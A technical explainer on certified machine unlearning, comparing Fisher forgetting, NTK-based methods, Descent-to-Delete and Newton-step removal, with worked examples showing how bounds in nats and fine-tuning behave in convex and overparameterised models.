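F = average of ∇ln p(y | x) ∇ln p(y | x)ᵀ.

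Here x is an image from the remaining data, y is a label drawn from the model's own predictions for that image, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Each diagonal entry measures how strongly the predictions respond to one weight. Computing the matrix requires only first derivatives, and its eigenvalues are never negative. It equals the Hessian for logistic regression but only approximates it for a deep network.

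The full matrix for a million weights has a trillion entries, so the experiments use only the diagonal. The diagonal was too crude for a Newton step but good enough for choosing the noise, so Fisher forgetting only adds noise:

S(w) = w + (λσ_h²)^(1/4) F^(−1/4) n,

where n is standard Gaussian noise. Weights that the remaining data depends on get little noise, and weights that it hardly uses get a lot. If one weight's Fisher value is 10,000 times smaller than another's, it gets 10 times as much noise. In the experiments, F^(−1/2) worked better than F^(−1/4), which makes the difference 100 times.

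The noise is meant to destroy weights that mattered only for the forget set. To illustrate, the researchers trained two networks on handwritten digits with the same seed, one with the fives and one without. Some filters were identical in both networks. Others had specialised in recognising fives in the first network and were different in the second, and scrubbing destroys these specialised filters.

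Like plain fine-tuning, though, this procedure doesn't use the forget set; it computes the noise from only the remaining data and the current weights. Without a shift, the noise also has to mask the entire distance between the original and the retrained model. In the earlier example with ten numbers, skipping the shift made both the bound and the damage to the model twenty times larger.

The first paper has a second version, variational forgetting, for cases where the loss is so irregular that gradients at a single point are misleading. It finds the noise covariance Σ by minimising

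average of L_Dr(w + n) − λ ln |Σ|.

The first term penalises noise that raises the loss on the remaining data. The second rewards a larger determinant |Σ|, which measures the volume that the noise fills. Together they favour adding noise in every direction, with more in directions where it raises the loss less. For a single weight with a quadratic loss of curvature B, the best variance is 2λ/B, so the standard deviation scales as B^(−1/2), the same scaling that worked better for Fisher forgetting.

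### What the bounds rule out

The table gives the results for All-CNN, a small convolutional network.

| Forget set | Test error, retrained | Test error, Fisher | Bound, Fisher | Bound, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 faces of one celebrity | 10.3% | 14.5% | 3,300 nats | 3,000 nats |
| All faces of one celebrity | 18.4% | 21.0% | 13,200 nats | 12,000 nats |
| 100 CIFAR-10 images of one class | 14.6% | 19.8% | 33,400 nats | 21,600 nats |
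| A whole CIFAR-10 class | 21.1% | 23.7% | 458,100 nats | 371,500 nats |

For a slimmed-down ResNet-18 the Fisher bounds range from 2,600 to 235,400 nats.

Whether an example was in the training data is a yes-or-no fact, so it contains at most 0.69 nats of information. A complete list of which of 100 images were used contains at most 69 nats. A bound of 3,300 nats therefore doesn't rule out any membership attack, even one that identifies every removed face without error, though such an attack may not exist.

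The bound does rule out some cruder attacks, though a person who asks to be forgotten probably wants more protection than it gives. A bound of 3,300 nats is about 600 bytes, and a single uncompressed colour image of 32 by 32 pixels takes 3,072 bytes. If the bound is similar for other forget sets, an attacker could not reconstruct all 100 faces pixel by pixel. The bound for the CIFAR-10 class is about 83 kilobytes, enough for 27 uncompressed images out of several thousand.

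Adding more noise would not make the guarantee useful. The part of the bound that comes from the distance between the models is inversely proportional to the square of the noise. Reducing it from 3,300 nats to 0.69, the level at which the bound only begins to restrict a membership attack, would require at least 69 times as much noise. If the loss is quadratic, the extra loss caused by the noise grows with the square of the noise, so it would be almost 4,800 times larger. The existing noise already raises the error on the remaining faces from zero to 4.8 percent.

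The figures are so large partly because the bound adds up contributions from every weight. In a network with a million weights, an average of only 0.0033 nats per weight adds up to 3,300 nats. Calculating the bound also requires the retrained model.

Golatkar and colleagues reply that the bound assumes an attacker with unlimited power. But then the case for forgetting in a deep network depends on tests against particular attacks, and the theorem was supposed to make such tests unnecessary.

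Those tests gave mixed results. Scrubbed networks took longer than any baseline to relearn the forget set, which brought them closer to the retrained network's time. Their confidence on the forget set was also closer to the retrained network's. But after Fisher forgetting, the network misclassified only 8 percent of the 100 removed faces, compared with 15.3 percent for the retrained network. The certificate compares the scrubbed network with a *noisy* retrained one, which would presumably make even more mistakes, so the true gap is probably wider.

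### An attacker who sees only the outputs

Many different sets of weights can make a deep network give the same outputs on every test image. Golatkar and colleagues call these solutions the null space. Removing training examples can change where in the null space the weights end up. An attacker who has the weights can exploit that change, even though the network behaves the same.

*Forgetting Outside the Box* therefore adds a bound for a black-box attacker, who can submit images and see the outputs but cannot inspect the weights. With Gaussian noise, the main term of the new bound is

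Δfᵀ (J Σ₀ Jᵀ)⁻¹ Δf.

Δf is the difference between the outputs of the scrubbed and the retrained network on the attacker's images. J is the gradient of the retrained network's outputs with respect to its weights, and Σ₀ is the covariance of the noise added to those weights. J Σ₀ Jᵀ is therefore the covariance of the resulting noise in the outputs, and the size of this matrix depends on the number of queries, not the number of weights. The formula is approximate because it treats the network as linear over the range of the noise.

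A model with two weights, u and v, shows the difference. Both weights start at zero. The output is u for image A and u + v for image B, and the targets are 1 and 3. Training on both images leads to u = 1 and v = 2. Training on A alone leads to u = 1 but leaves v at 0, because the output for A does not depend on v.

Suppose the developer has to forget B and only adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each weight. For an attacker with the weights, the bound is 200 nats, because the values of v differ by 2. For an attacker who can only query image A, the bound is zero, because both models output 1 plus the same noise. If the attacker queries image B, the outputs are 3 and 1, and the bound is 100 nats.

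In experiments on real networks, too, the bound for a single query was orders of magnitude smaller than the bound for an attacker with the weights, at the same accuracy. Querying with images from the forget set revealed more than querying with other images. The formula also suggests that an attacker could learn more by finding an image for which J is small, because the noise would then barely affect the output and even a tiny difference between the models would be detectable.

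The protection covers only a fixed number of queries. Golatkar and colleagues leave open whether an attacker with unlimited queries could work out all the weights, in which case hiding them would achieve nothing. The new bound still requires a retrained model for comparison. Golatkar and colleagues chose this kind of bound because they consider bounds computed in advance "impossible or vacuous" for models as complex as deep networks.

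### Predicting where retraining would land

The second paper also restores the shift that the first had dropped. The Newton step cannot supply this shift. In the two-weight model, for example, the loss on image A is ½(u − 1)², which does not depend on v. The curvature in the direction of v is therefore zero, so the Hessian has no inverse. The original model, at u = 1 and v = 2, already minimizes this loss, as does every other point with u = 1. The loss on the remaining data does not show that retraining would end at v = 0, because that depends on where training started and which directions it could move in.

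In a network with more weights than training examples, the Hessian is usually degenerate, meaning that the loss is flat in many directions. The Hessian doesn't determine where in this flat region training would stop.

Golatkar and colleagues get that information by approximating the network with a linear one. During fine-tuning, the weights of a pre-trained network usually stay close to their starting values θ₀. Near θ₀, the output for an image x is roughly

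f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀),

where f₀ is the pre-trained network's output and θ the current weights. For a model of this form with a squared loss, a formula gives the end point of training. It uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a matrix with entries for every pair of training examples. Each entry is the inner product of two examples' gradients, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for the other.

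The shift is the difference between two of these end points, one for the remaining data and one for all the data. It can be written as

h(w) = w − P G M r.

G contains the gradients of the outputs for the forget set. P removes the part of these gradients that can be written as a combination of the remaining examples' gradients, because training on the remaining data would have moved the weights in those directions anyway. The vector r contains the retrained model's errors on the forget set, and M adjusts for the lengths and overlap of the gradients after P is applied.

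In the two-weight model, the gradient for B is (1, 1) and the gradient for A is (1, 0). Removing the part they share leaves (0, 1). The retrained model would output 1 for image B, where the target is 3, so the error is 2. M is 1 here. The shift therefore subtracts 2 from v and takes the model from (1, 2) to (1, 0), exactly where retraining would have ended. (The paper's printed formula has two signs reversed and would give (1, 6).)

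In this example the model is linear, so the answer is exact. A real network is only approximately linear, so the supplement lists several adjustments. Golatkar and colleagues make weight decay pull the weights towards their pre-trained values instead of zero, to keep the network in the region where the approximation works. They also found that the linear model correctly predicts the direction of training but usually underestimates the distance, so they rescale the shift with a geometric construction they call the trapezium trick. For classification, they replace one of the theory's curvature matrices with the identity matrix because this works better in practice.

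These are sensible engineering choices, but the proof that the shift is optimal does not cover the adjusted version. The method still adds Fisher noise to mask the remaining error. A developer must also train the original model with the changed weight decay, so the tested procedure cannot be applied as is to a network that was trained without it.

The tests used very small datasets of 500 training images. For both CIFAR-10 and Lacuna-10, Golatkar and colleagues took 100 images from each of five classes, then removed 25 images of one class. They compared the results with a retrained network on errors, relearn time and a membership attack based on the network's confidence. The new method came within the retrained network's range on these measures. To forget as thoroughly, Fisher forgetting needed so much noise that it made many more mistakes on the remaining and test images.

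The main obstacle to larger tests is the matrix P. Computing it directly takes memory proportional to the square of the product of two numbers, the remaining images and the classes. With 475 remaining images and five classes, P has about 5.6 million entries. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and ten classes, it would have 250 billion, which take up a terabyte at four bytes each. The computing time grows with the same square, multiplied by the number of weights. The paper says the method is not ready for production and suggests building up the matrix in steps without storing it in full.

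### How the methods fared in later tests

The noise-based approach has done well on simple models. *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* (2021) compared three unlearning methods for linear classifiers and found that the Fisher method offered the best certifiability overall, though it was slower than one of the other two, especially on larger datasets. In these models the Fisher matrix is exact or nearly exact.

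The results are much worse on deep networks. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, tried to make a ResNet-18 forget 100 random CIFAR-10 images. After Fisher forgetting, the network's accuracy on the remaining data was 12.7 percent, compared with 91.5 percent for a retrained network and 10 percent for random guessing. The procedure took 3,225 seconds, while retraining took 308. When the forget set was one class of CIFAR-100, accuracy fell to 1.2 percent and the procedure took 16 times as long as retraining. Less noise would have preserved more accuracy but made the bound larger. *Layer Attack Unlearning* (2023) also reports low accuracy and long computing times for Fisher forgetting.

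Kurmanji and colleagues tested both methods with the original researchers' code, similar pre-training and the same small datasets. In one experiment, they swapped the labels of 100 images between two classes, then tried to unlearn the mislabelled images. On test images, the original ResNet confused the two classes 92 times and a retrained one 18 times. There were still 79 confusions after Fisher forgetting and 52 after the NTK method. Fisher forgetting also caused new mistakes on the remaining data. Kurmanji and colleagues suspect that these problems stem from the methods' assumptions, particularly the assumption that the ideal unlearned model lies close to the original one, but they do not test this.

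The NTK method did better in a more recent comparison. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) trained networks without pre-training on 1,000 images from five CIFAR-10 classes and removed 100 images of one class. A retrained network misclassified 8.3 percent of the removed images, compared with 7.0 percent after the NTK method and 12.7 percent after Fisher forgetting, which also reduced test accuracy from 95.4 to 88.8 percent. A membership attack failed to recognise 27 percent of the removed images as training data in the retrained network. It failed on only 16 percent after the NTK method, which therefore left too much of a trace, and on 47 percent after Fisher forgetting, which made the images harder to recognise than retraining did.

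The network after Fisher forgetting differed from the retrained one by 9.5 percentage points, averaged over four accuracy measures. The original network, before any forgetting, differed by only 7.8 points. Hsu and colleagues list Fisher forgetting among the methods with a formal guarantee, and note that such guarantees do not necessarily imply a small gap on measures like these.

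## When is fine-tuning itself guaranteed to forget?

The Gaussian formula in the first Eternal Sunshine paper converts the distance between an unlearned and a retrained model into a limit on what an attacker can learn, but measuring that distance requires retraining. If the loss is strongly convex, a theorem bounds the distance in advance, because every step of fine-tuning on the remaining data shrinks it by at least a known factor, wherever the weights started.

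### Why the starting point stops mattering

A loss is strongly convex if it curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount m > 0. The losses for linear and logistic regression are strongly convex once the developer adds a penalty on large weights, (m/2)‖w‖². A strongly convex loss on the remaining data has exactly one lowest point, w*. Retraining and fine-tuning both minimise this loss, so both move towards w* and differ only in where they start.

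How fast they get there depends on m and on the largest curvature, M. Suppose the loss is quadratic with Hessian H. The gradient at w is then H(w − w*), and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

wₜ₊₁ − w* = (I − ηH)(wₜ − w*).

In a direction with curvature h, the step multiplies the distance by 1 − ηh. If η is too small, the weights hardly move in the flattest direction, where h = m. If it is too large, they overshoot in the steepest, where h = M. The best compromise is η = 2/(m + M), and the distance then shrinks in every direction by at least the factor

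ρ = (M − m)/(M + m) = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1).

The ratio κ = M/m is called the condition number. After t steps, the distance to w* is at most ρᵗ times the starting distance. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) relies on a standard theorem that gives the same factor for any strongly convex loss with curvature at most M, quadratic or not.

*Langevin Unlearning* (2024) applies the same contraction to any two sets of weights. With a learning rate η of at most 1/M, a gradient step multiplies the distance between them by at most 1 − ηm. If one model was trained with the forget set and another without it, fine-tuning both on the remaining data therefore steadily shrinks the difference the forget set made.

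All of this requires m to be positive, which it is not when many different weights fit the remaining data equally well.

### From distance to nats

If the developer fine-tunes and then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, the KL divergence from a retrained model with the same noise is d²/(2σ²), where d is the Euclidean distance between the two models' weights before the noise is added.

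With a condition number of 10, a starting distance of 0.1 and σ = 0.001, the divergence before fine-tuning is 0.01/0.000002 = 5,000 nats. The contraction factor ρ is 9/11, or about 0.82, so each step removes at least 18 percent of the distance and 33 percent of the divergence.

| Fine-tuning steps | Distance left, at most | KL divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 5,000 nats |
| 10 | 0.013 | 90 nats |
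| 20 | 0.0018 | 1.6 nats |
| 30 | 0.00024 | 0.03 nats |
| 50 | 0.0000044 | 0.00001 nats |

At step 23 the bound drops below 0.69 nats, the amount of information in a yes-or-no fact. After 50 steps it is almost zero, and the model satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning with ε of about 0.02 and δ = 0.00001.

The condition number matters a great deal. If it were 1,000 instead of 10, the same reduction would take about 5,000 steps.

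### Descent-to-Delete

Neel and colleagues built a complete unlearning method on this argument:

1. Train by gradient descent on all the data until the weights are very close to the lowest point of the loss.
2. Publish a copy of the weights with Gaussian noise added, and keep the exact weights private.
3. When somebody asks to delete an example (or add one), update the dataset and run a fixed number of gradient steps, I, from the private weights.
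4. Publish the result with fresh noise.

Apart from the noise, this is close to the fine-tuning loop described earlier, with two differences. Each step uses the gradient on the whole dataset instead of a small batch, so it requires a full pass through the data. And if a step takes the weights outside a chosen bounded region, a projection moves them to the nearest point inside it.

To set the noise in advance, the developer needs an upper limit on the starting distance, which is how far deleting one example moves the lowest point. If no example's gradient is longer than L, this distance is at most 2L/(mn), where n is the number of examples. The gradients of all n examples cancel at the old lowest point, so without the deleted example, the average gradient there has length at most L/(n − 1). Since the curvature is at least m, the new lowest point is at most L/(m(n − 1)) away, which is no more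 than 2L/(mn). With L = 1, m = 0.01 and n = 2,000, the limit is 0.1, as in the example above.

The cap on the gradients requires a bounded region, because the gradient of a strongly convex loss grows without limit as the weights move away from the minimum. Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *Descend or Rewind?*, call this combination of assumptions "highly constrained".

Under these assumptions, the published model satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning after every request if the noise has standard deviation

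σ = 4√2 · L ρᴵ / [ mn (1 − ρᴵ) (√(ln(1/δ) + ε) − √ln(1/δ)) ].

The reference model is retrained on the current data and published with the same noise. The theorem also assumes that additions always keep the dataset at least half its original size.

With the numbers above, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a developer who takes 10 steps per request must add noise of 0.30 to each weight. With 25 steps the noise falls to 0.013, and with 50 it falls to 0.00009. More computation therefore gives a more accurate model with the same guarantee.

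If a loss is convex but not strongly convex, Neel and colleagues add the penalty (m/2)‖w‖² to it. A larger m reduces the noise but moves the solution further from the one the developer wanted. Even with the best m, doubling the number of steps reduces the main term of the error bound by only about 24 percent, whereas in the strongly convex example a single extra step reduces it by about a third.

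### A long series of requests

A company may receive thousands of deletion requests, and small errors could add up. In Descent-to-Delete they do not. Let e be the distance left over from earlier requests. A new request moves the lowest point by at most 4L/(mn), twice the earlier limit because the dataset may have halved, and the I steps then shrink the total:

new e ≤ ρᴵ (e + 4L/(mn)).

So e never exceeds (4L/(mn)) · ρᴵ/(1 − ρᴵ), which is about 0.000009 in the example with 50 steps. This bound holds for any number of requests because the gradient steps for each request also shrink the error left by earlier ones.

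The private copy of the weights is the weak point, because it has no added noise and no guarantee. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) criticises definitions of unlearning that allow such private models. It constructs an algorithm that meets the definition after every request but stores a deleted record in its private state and leaks a little of it through each published model, until an observer can identify the record. The algorithm is artificial, and the result doesn't show that Descent-to-Delete leaks this way, but it does mean that certifying each published model separately isn't enough to certify the whole series.

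Neel and colleagues also give a version with no private copy, which starts each round of fine-tuning from the noisy published weights. This fine-tuning has to undo the old noise as well as the deletion, so it needs more steps. For a model with 1,000 weights and the numbers above, their theorem requires at least 39 steps, plus about 15 more for the first request and 18 for the millionth. They could not do the same for losses that are convex but not strongly convex.

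Deletion requests may also depend on what the company has published. A person might ask only after noticing that the current model seems to reveal something about them. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) reports that earlier methods whose guarantees cover a fixed list of requests can fail when requests depend on published models. According to Neel and colleagues, the basic algorithm's guarantee still holds in this case. They also propose a variant that splits the data into random parts and fine-tunes only the models for the affected parts, but its analysis assumes that requests don't depend on the published models.

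### How much work does it save?

Fine-tuning starts closer to w* than retraining does, but each step shrinks the distance by the same factor in both cases, so starting closer saves only a fixed number of steps. Suppose retraining starts at a distance of 10 and fine-tuning at 0.1. With ρ = 9/11, retraining takes 23 steps to reduce its distance to about 0.1, so it needs 73 steps to get as close as fine-tuning gets in 50.

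The saving grows with the dataset because one deletion matters less in a larger dataset. With two million examples instead of 2,000, fine-tuning would start at 0.0001 and reach the same precision in 16 steps, while retraining would still need 73. Mu and Klabjan point out that fine-tuning may save nothing if the initial weights for retraining are close enough to the lowest point.

Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, also find only a logarithmic speed-up from continuing from the original model. The unlearned model's error on new data shrinks at the same rate as the retrained model's. They prove that no unlearning method can improve on retraining's accuracy by more than a factor that depends on the condition number, unless ε is at least comparable to the number of weights. For a model with 1,000 weights, an ε that large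 would guarantee almost nothing. So in the strongly convex case, the only reason to prefer fine-tuning to retraining is that it takes less computing.

Developers usually fine-tune with small random batches, which the original theorem does not cover. Mu and Klabjan say that the fine-tuning baseline in virtually all unlearning papers is based on this stochastic version of Descent-to-Delete. They prove a guarantee for it on strongly convex losses, without requiring the cap on the gradients, as long as the forget set is a small enough share of the data.

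With random batches, their proof can limit only the average distance between the unlearned and retrained models, and an unlucky run could end further away. They use Markov's inequality to limit how often the distance greatly exceeds its average. They call the effect on the noise small, but their formula multiplies the noise by 1/√δ. With δ = 0.00001, that is 316 times as much noise as they would need if the distance were certain to stay within the same limit.

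*Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) shows that Descent-to-Delete can get the same certificate with less noise. The usual noise calculation uses a curvature m that must hold for every possible dataset. But an unlearning certificate only compares models that share the same remaining data, so the developer can use the curvature of the loss on that data, which is often higher.

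### One Newton step instead of many gradient steps

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, reach a similar guarantee by a different route. They work with linear models that have a penalty on large weights, and remove an example with a single Newton step:

w⁻ = w + H⁻¹Δ.

Δ is the deleted example's contribution to the gradient, including its share of the penalty, and H is the Hessian on the remaining data. For least-squares regression, the loss is quadratic, so the step is exact and needs no noise. For logistic regression, the step leaves a small error, which the paper bounds.

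Even a tiny error can reveal a deleted example, so Guo and colleagues add noise during training, instead of afterwards, to hide the error. The developer adds a random linear term, b·w, to the loss before training the original model. An attacker who finds a small leftover gradient then cannot tell whether it comes from a deleted example or from a slightly different draw of b. This means the developer has to plan for deletion before training begins.

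Unlike in Descent-to-Delete, errors can accumulate here across requests. The Newton step corrects only for the examples in the current request, not for errors left by earlier requests, so the bound on the total error grows in proportion to the number of requests. The algorithm keeps a running total, and when it exceeds a budget set by the noise, the developer must retrain. Deleting several examples in one batch is faster, but the worst-case bound then grows with the square of the batch size.

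Within that budget, the method is fast. Guo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a million photographs of scenes, using features from a network trained on public images. A removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. With ε = 1, the classifiers could handle more than 10,000 removals before retraining, but preparing them for removals lowered test accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 percent.

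In another experiment, where a model was trained to tell handwritten threes from eights, the oddly shaped digits influenced the weights most and were the hardest to remove. The person with the most unusual data may therefore use up the largest share of the budget.

The choice between the two methods depends mainly on model size and the number of requests. A Newton step requires inverting the Hessian, which is practical for a few thousand weights but not for millions. Gradient steps avoid the inversion, but each one in Descent-to-Delete takes a pass through the remaining data.

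Large deletion requests also favour gradient steps. The error rate that Regehr and colleagues derive for a Newton-step method has an extra term that grows with the fourth power of the number of deleted examples. Ignoring constants, this term exceeds the ordinary error from losing the data at about εn/d deletions, where n is the number of examples and d is the number of weights. With a million examples, 1,000 weights and ε = 1, that is 1,000 deletions.

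Neel and colleagues add that their method limits what an attacker can learn by comparing the models published before and after a deletion, because each model has its own noise. A method with random training but a deterministic deletion step, such as the one by Guo and colleagues, lacks this protection.

### Making a deep network strongly convex

In their image classifiers, Guo and colleagues delete data only from the last, linear part of the model and keep the network that computes the features fixed. *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2020), the third Eternal Sunshine paper, extends this idea to more of the network. It is the first of the three to give fine-tuning a theoretical basis.

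The method divides the training data into two parts. Core data, such as a large public collection of images, will never have to be forgotten. User data may have to be. The weights are divided in the same way. The developer first trains a network on the core data in the usual way, which gives the core weights c. These then stay fixed, and the developer trains a second set, the user weights u, on the user data. The complete model is

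f(x) = f_c(x) + ∇f_c(x) · u.

Here f_c is the core network and u is the change in the weights. The formula is the linear approximation from *Forgetting Outside the Box*, which used it only to predict the result of retraining an ordinary network. In this case the developer trains the linear model itself, so the approximation causes no error in the forgetting step. The model is still a complicated function of the image x, but it is linear in u.

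The loss for the user weights is

½ · average of ‖f(x) − y‖² + (m/2)‖u‖²,

where y is the correct label written as a vector. The squared error is quadratic in u. It may be flat in some directions, but the penalty adds curvature m in every direction. The loss is therefore strongly convex, even though the core network is an ordinary deep network.

If every user asks for deletion, the developer can set u to zero, which leaves exactly the core network. For a smaller forget set, the ideal step is again a Newton step, u − H⁻¹g, where g and H are the gradient and the Hessian on the remaining user data. The Hessian is too large to store, so Golatkar and colleagues find v = H⁻¹g by minimising

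½ vᵀHv − gᵀv

with stochastic gradient descent. They subtract the result from u and add Gaussian noise to hide the remaining error.

### What the theorem bounds

Theorem 1 limits the information that the user weights still hold about all the deleted data after any number of equally large requests:

information ≤ [ qᵗ c₀ (c₁ r²/σ² + d) + c₂/(Bσ²) ] / [ 1 − (1 + α) qᵗ ].

- **qᵗ**, with q = 1 − (m/M)², is the effect of t steps of stochastic gradient descent. It plays the role of ρ in Descent-to-Delete but applies to the squared distance and is much closer to 1. With a condition number of 10, q is 0.99, while ρ² is 0.67, so about 2,000 small-batch steps replace 50 full-gradient steps.
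- **r²/σ²** is the squared effect of one request relative to the noise, where r is the share of the data that the request removes. Cutting a request to a tenth of its size makes this term a hundred times smaller.
- **d** is the number of user weights. It comes from the noise of the previous request, which the new round of fine-tuning has to undo. That noise adds about dσ² to the squared distance, and dividing by σ² leaves d.
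- **c₂/(Bσ²)** comes from the randomness of batches of size B. It does not shrink with more steps, only with larger batches or more noise.
- **The denominator** accounts for errors carried over from earlier requests. As in Descent-to-Delete, their total stays bounded. The proof can choose α, as long as the denominator remains positive.

The constants c₀, c₁ and c₂ do not depend on the number of requests. The theorem does not require full gradients, a bounded region or a cap on the gradients, all of which Golatkar and colleagues consider impractical or unusual in deep learning.

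But at the settings used in the experiments, the bound appears to be too loose to be useful. For CIFAR-10, consider three passes through the data with the training batch size of 64 and a penalty of 0.0005. Even if the largest curvature M is only 1, q is 0.99999975, and 2,300 steps reduce qᵗ by less than a tenth of a percent. The bound then exceeds 20 million nats per weight. The experiments also used momentum and a falling learning rate, which the theorem doesn't cover. So the theorem shows which quantities help forgetting, but the evidence that a few passes are enough has to come from the experiments.

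### Where fine-tuning comes in

Minimising the expression for v looks different from fine-tuning, but each step does the same thing. A gradient step on v with learning rate η is

v → v + η(g − Hv).

Because the loss is quadratic, g − Hv is exactly its gradient on the remaining data at the weights u − v. Each step therefore changes u − v by −η times this gradient, as fine-tuning from u does.

The main method differs from fine-tuning only in how it estimates that gradient. It computes g once over all the remaining data and estimates only Hv from small batches. Golatkar and colleagues note that estimating both from the same batch gives ordinary stochastic fine-tuning on the remaining data.

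They compared the two versions by removing 10 percent of the training data in ten requests. Both worked, but with the same number of steps and noise between 0.00001 and 0.001, the version with the complete gradient left less information in the weights and had a lower test error. They attribute this to lower variance and faster convergence. The variance is probably lower because v is small after a small deletion, so a batch estimate of Hv is only slightly off. An estimate of g from 64 images contains those images' individual errors, which can be large even when the average over all the data is almost zero.

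The theorem is stated for the version with the complete gradient. The argument should also work for fine-tuning with noise, though with different constants, because it relies mainly on a convergence result for ordinary stochastic gradient descent on strongly convex losses. Without noise, there would again be no finite bound.

### Cost and limits

Golatkar and colleagues tested the method on six datasets with a ResNet-50, a larger image classifier than those in the first two papers. Two or three passes through the data were enough for each request, compared with 50 for retraining, which made forgetting 16 to 25 times faster. For three of the datasets, the tests with readout functions used four passes, which made it about 12 times faster.

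After ten requests, the model was close to a retrained one in its errors, outputs, relearn time and vulnerability to a membership attack. Fisher forgetting did not match the retrained model, especially on relearn time. The retrained model had the same linear form, so these tests don't show that the method can remove data from an ordinary network.

The linear form loses little accuracy, according to the paper, but it requires changes before training. A standard ResNet-50 in linear form did only slightly better than a linear classifier on its last-layer features, so the researchers replaced its activation functions. They also made only the final layers linear. A developer therefore cannot apply the method to an ordinary trained network as it stands.

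A larger penalty m makes the loss more strongly convex, which helps forgetting, but too large a penalty reduces accuracy. The forgetting experiments used a penalty 50 to 100 times larger than the one used to measure how accurate the linear model could be.

The most serious restriction is that core data can never be deleted, because it shapes the core weights, which no forgetting step changes. This is harmless if the core data is public and permanent. But for the aircraft and bird datasets, the core data included a random 30 percent of the task's own training images. In the aircraft experiments, this improved both accuracy and forgetting compared with using only generic images. The method works better when the core data resembles the users' data, but somebody is then more likely to want part of the core data removed.

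Golatkar and colleagues themselves write that efficiently removing information directly from highly non-convex deep networks "still remains an unsolved problem at large".

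## Why does fine-tuning leave the data in place in an overparameterised model?

A model that fits the remaining data exactly has zero loss on that data, so the gradient is zero too. Fine-tuning moves the weights only along this gradient, so they stay where training on the full data left them.

Overparameterised models often fit all their training data this well. Many other settings of the weights, including the one that retraining would reach, would fit the remaining data equally well, so moving to any of them would not lower the loss.

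### The two-weight model again

The earlier model with two weights, u and v, also shows the effect of fine-tuning. The remaining example, A, has features (1, 0) and target 1, and the forgotten example, B, has features (1, 1) and target 3. Training on both examples gave weights (u, v) = (1, 2), and retraining from zero on A alone gave (1, 0).

The gradient of the loss on A is (u − 1, 0), which is zero at the weights (1, 2). Fine-tuning on A therefore leaves the weights unchanged for any learning rate and any number of steps, and the model still predicts 3 for B. The retrained model, whose weights are the shortest vector that fits A, predicts 1 for B.

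The second entry of the gradient is zero everywhere, not only where the model fits A. So if noise disturbed u, fine-tuning would bring it back to 1 without changing v.

### How slowly weight decay helps

Weight decay is the only part of the fine-tuning loss that acts on v. With the first Eternal Sunshine paper's learning rate of 0.01 and decay of 0.0005, it shrinks v by five parts in a million per step, so halving v takes ln 2 / 0.000005 ≈ 139,000 steps. If the remaining data were 45,000 images in batches of 128, that would be about 390 epochs. The usual ten epochs would reduce v from 2 to 1.965.

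A higher learning rate makes v shrink proportionally faster. *Challenging Forgets* (2024) describes typical settings. Retraining takes 182 epochs, with a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and falls along a cosine curve. Fine-tuning takes 10 epochs, with the best rate between 0.0001 and 0.1. At a constant rate of 0.1, v would halve in about 39 epochs. Fine-tuning for the full 182 epochs on the retraining schedule would save no time over retraining and would still leave about a fifth of v.

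In principle, though, weight decay does get there. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, analyse linear regression with an explicit penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖². The penalty makes the loss on the remaining data strongly convex, and its lowest point is the retrained model, so fine-tuning to convergence would be exact. They also derive how much retraining changes the prediction for any input x. With one forgotten example x_f among n, the change is

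(1/n) · xᵀH⁻¹x_f · e,

where H is the Hessian of the penalised loss on the remaining data and e is the original model's error on the forgotten example.

With a penalty of 0.0005, the original two-weight model misses the target for B by only 0.002. The curvature in the direction of v is also only 0.0005. A Newton step divides by this curvature, which magnifies the error about a thousandfold, to the full difference of 2 between the original and the retrained prediction. Gradient descent doesn't do this division, so it has to cover the same distance using a gradient of about 0.001.

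A neural network's penalised loss can have several minima, and Zhao and colleagues analyse it only locally. In their tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, they got the reference model by continuing to train from the original weights, so the tests can't show whether retraining from scratch would reach a different minimum.

### Fine-tuning as a projection

Ding and colleagues extend the argument to linear regression with any number of weights, provided there are fewer examples than weights. They describe the three models as solutions to three problems:

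- **Original model:** the shortest w that fits all the data, or w_o = argmin ‖w‖ subject to Xᵀw = y.
- **Fine-tuned model:** the w closest to the original weights that fits the fine-tuning data, or w_t = argmin ‖w − w_o‖ subject to X_tᵀw = y_t.
- **Retrained model:** the shortest w that fits the remaining data, or w_g = argmin ‖w‖ subject to X_rᵀw = y_r.

The columns of each matrix X are the examples' feature vectors. The fine-tuning data, X_t, can be all or part of the remaining data. Gradient descent on the squared error finds these solutions if it starts from zero, or from w_o for fine-tuning. This is because every gradient is a combination of the examples' feature vectors, so descent never moves the weights in any other direction.

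The solution to the second problem is

w_t = (I − P) w_o + P w*.

P projects onto the directions that the fine-tuning examples span, and w* is the set of true weights that generated the targets. The first term keeps the original weights in every direction orthogonal to that span, and the second supplies the values that fit the fine-tuning data. Since the original model already fits that data, P w* equals P w_o, and the sum is w_o. In the two-weight model, the terms are (0, 2) and (1, 0), which sum to the original (1, 2).

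Theorem 1 compares the losses of the fine-tuned and retrained models when the remaining data and the forget set share no features. The fine-tuned model has zero loss on both sets. The retrained model has zero loss on the remaining data but outputs zero for every forgotten example, because its training data contained none of their features. Its loss on the forget set is therefore the average squared target.

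Theorem 2 allows some features to occur in both the remaining and the forgotten data. Fine-tuning still leaves the loss at zero on both sets. The retrained model can use the shared features to predict the forgotten examples, as the two-weight model does when it predicts 1 for B, but those predictions are usually wrong.

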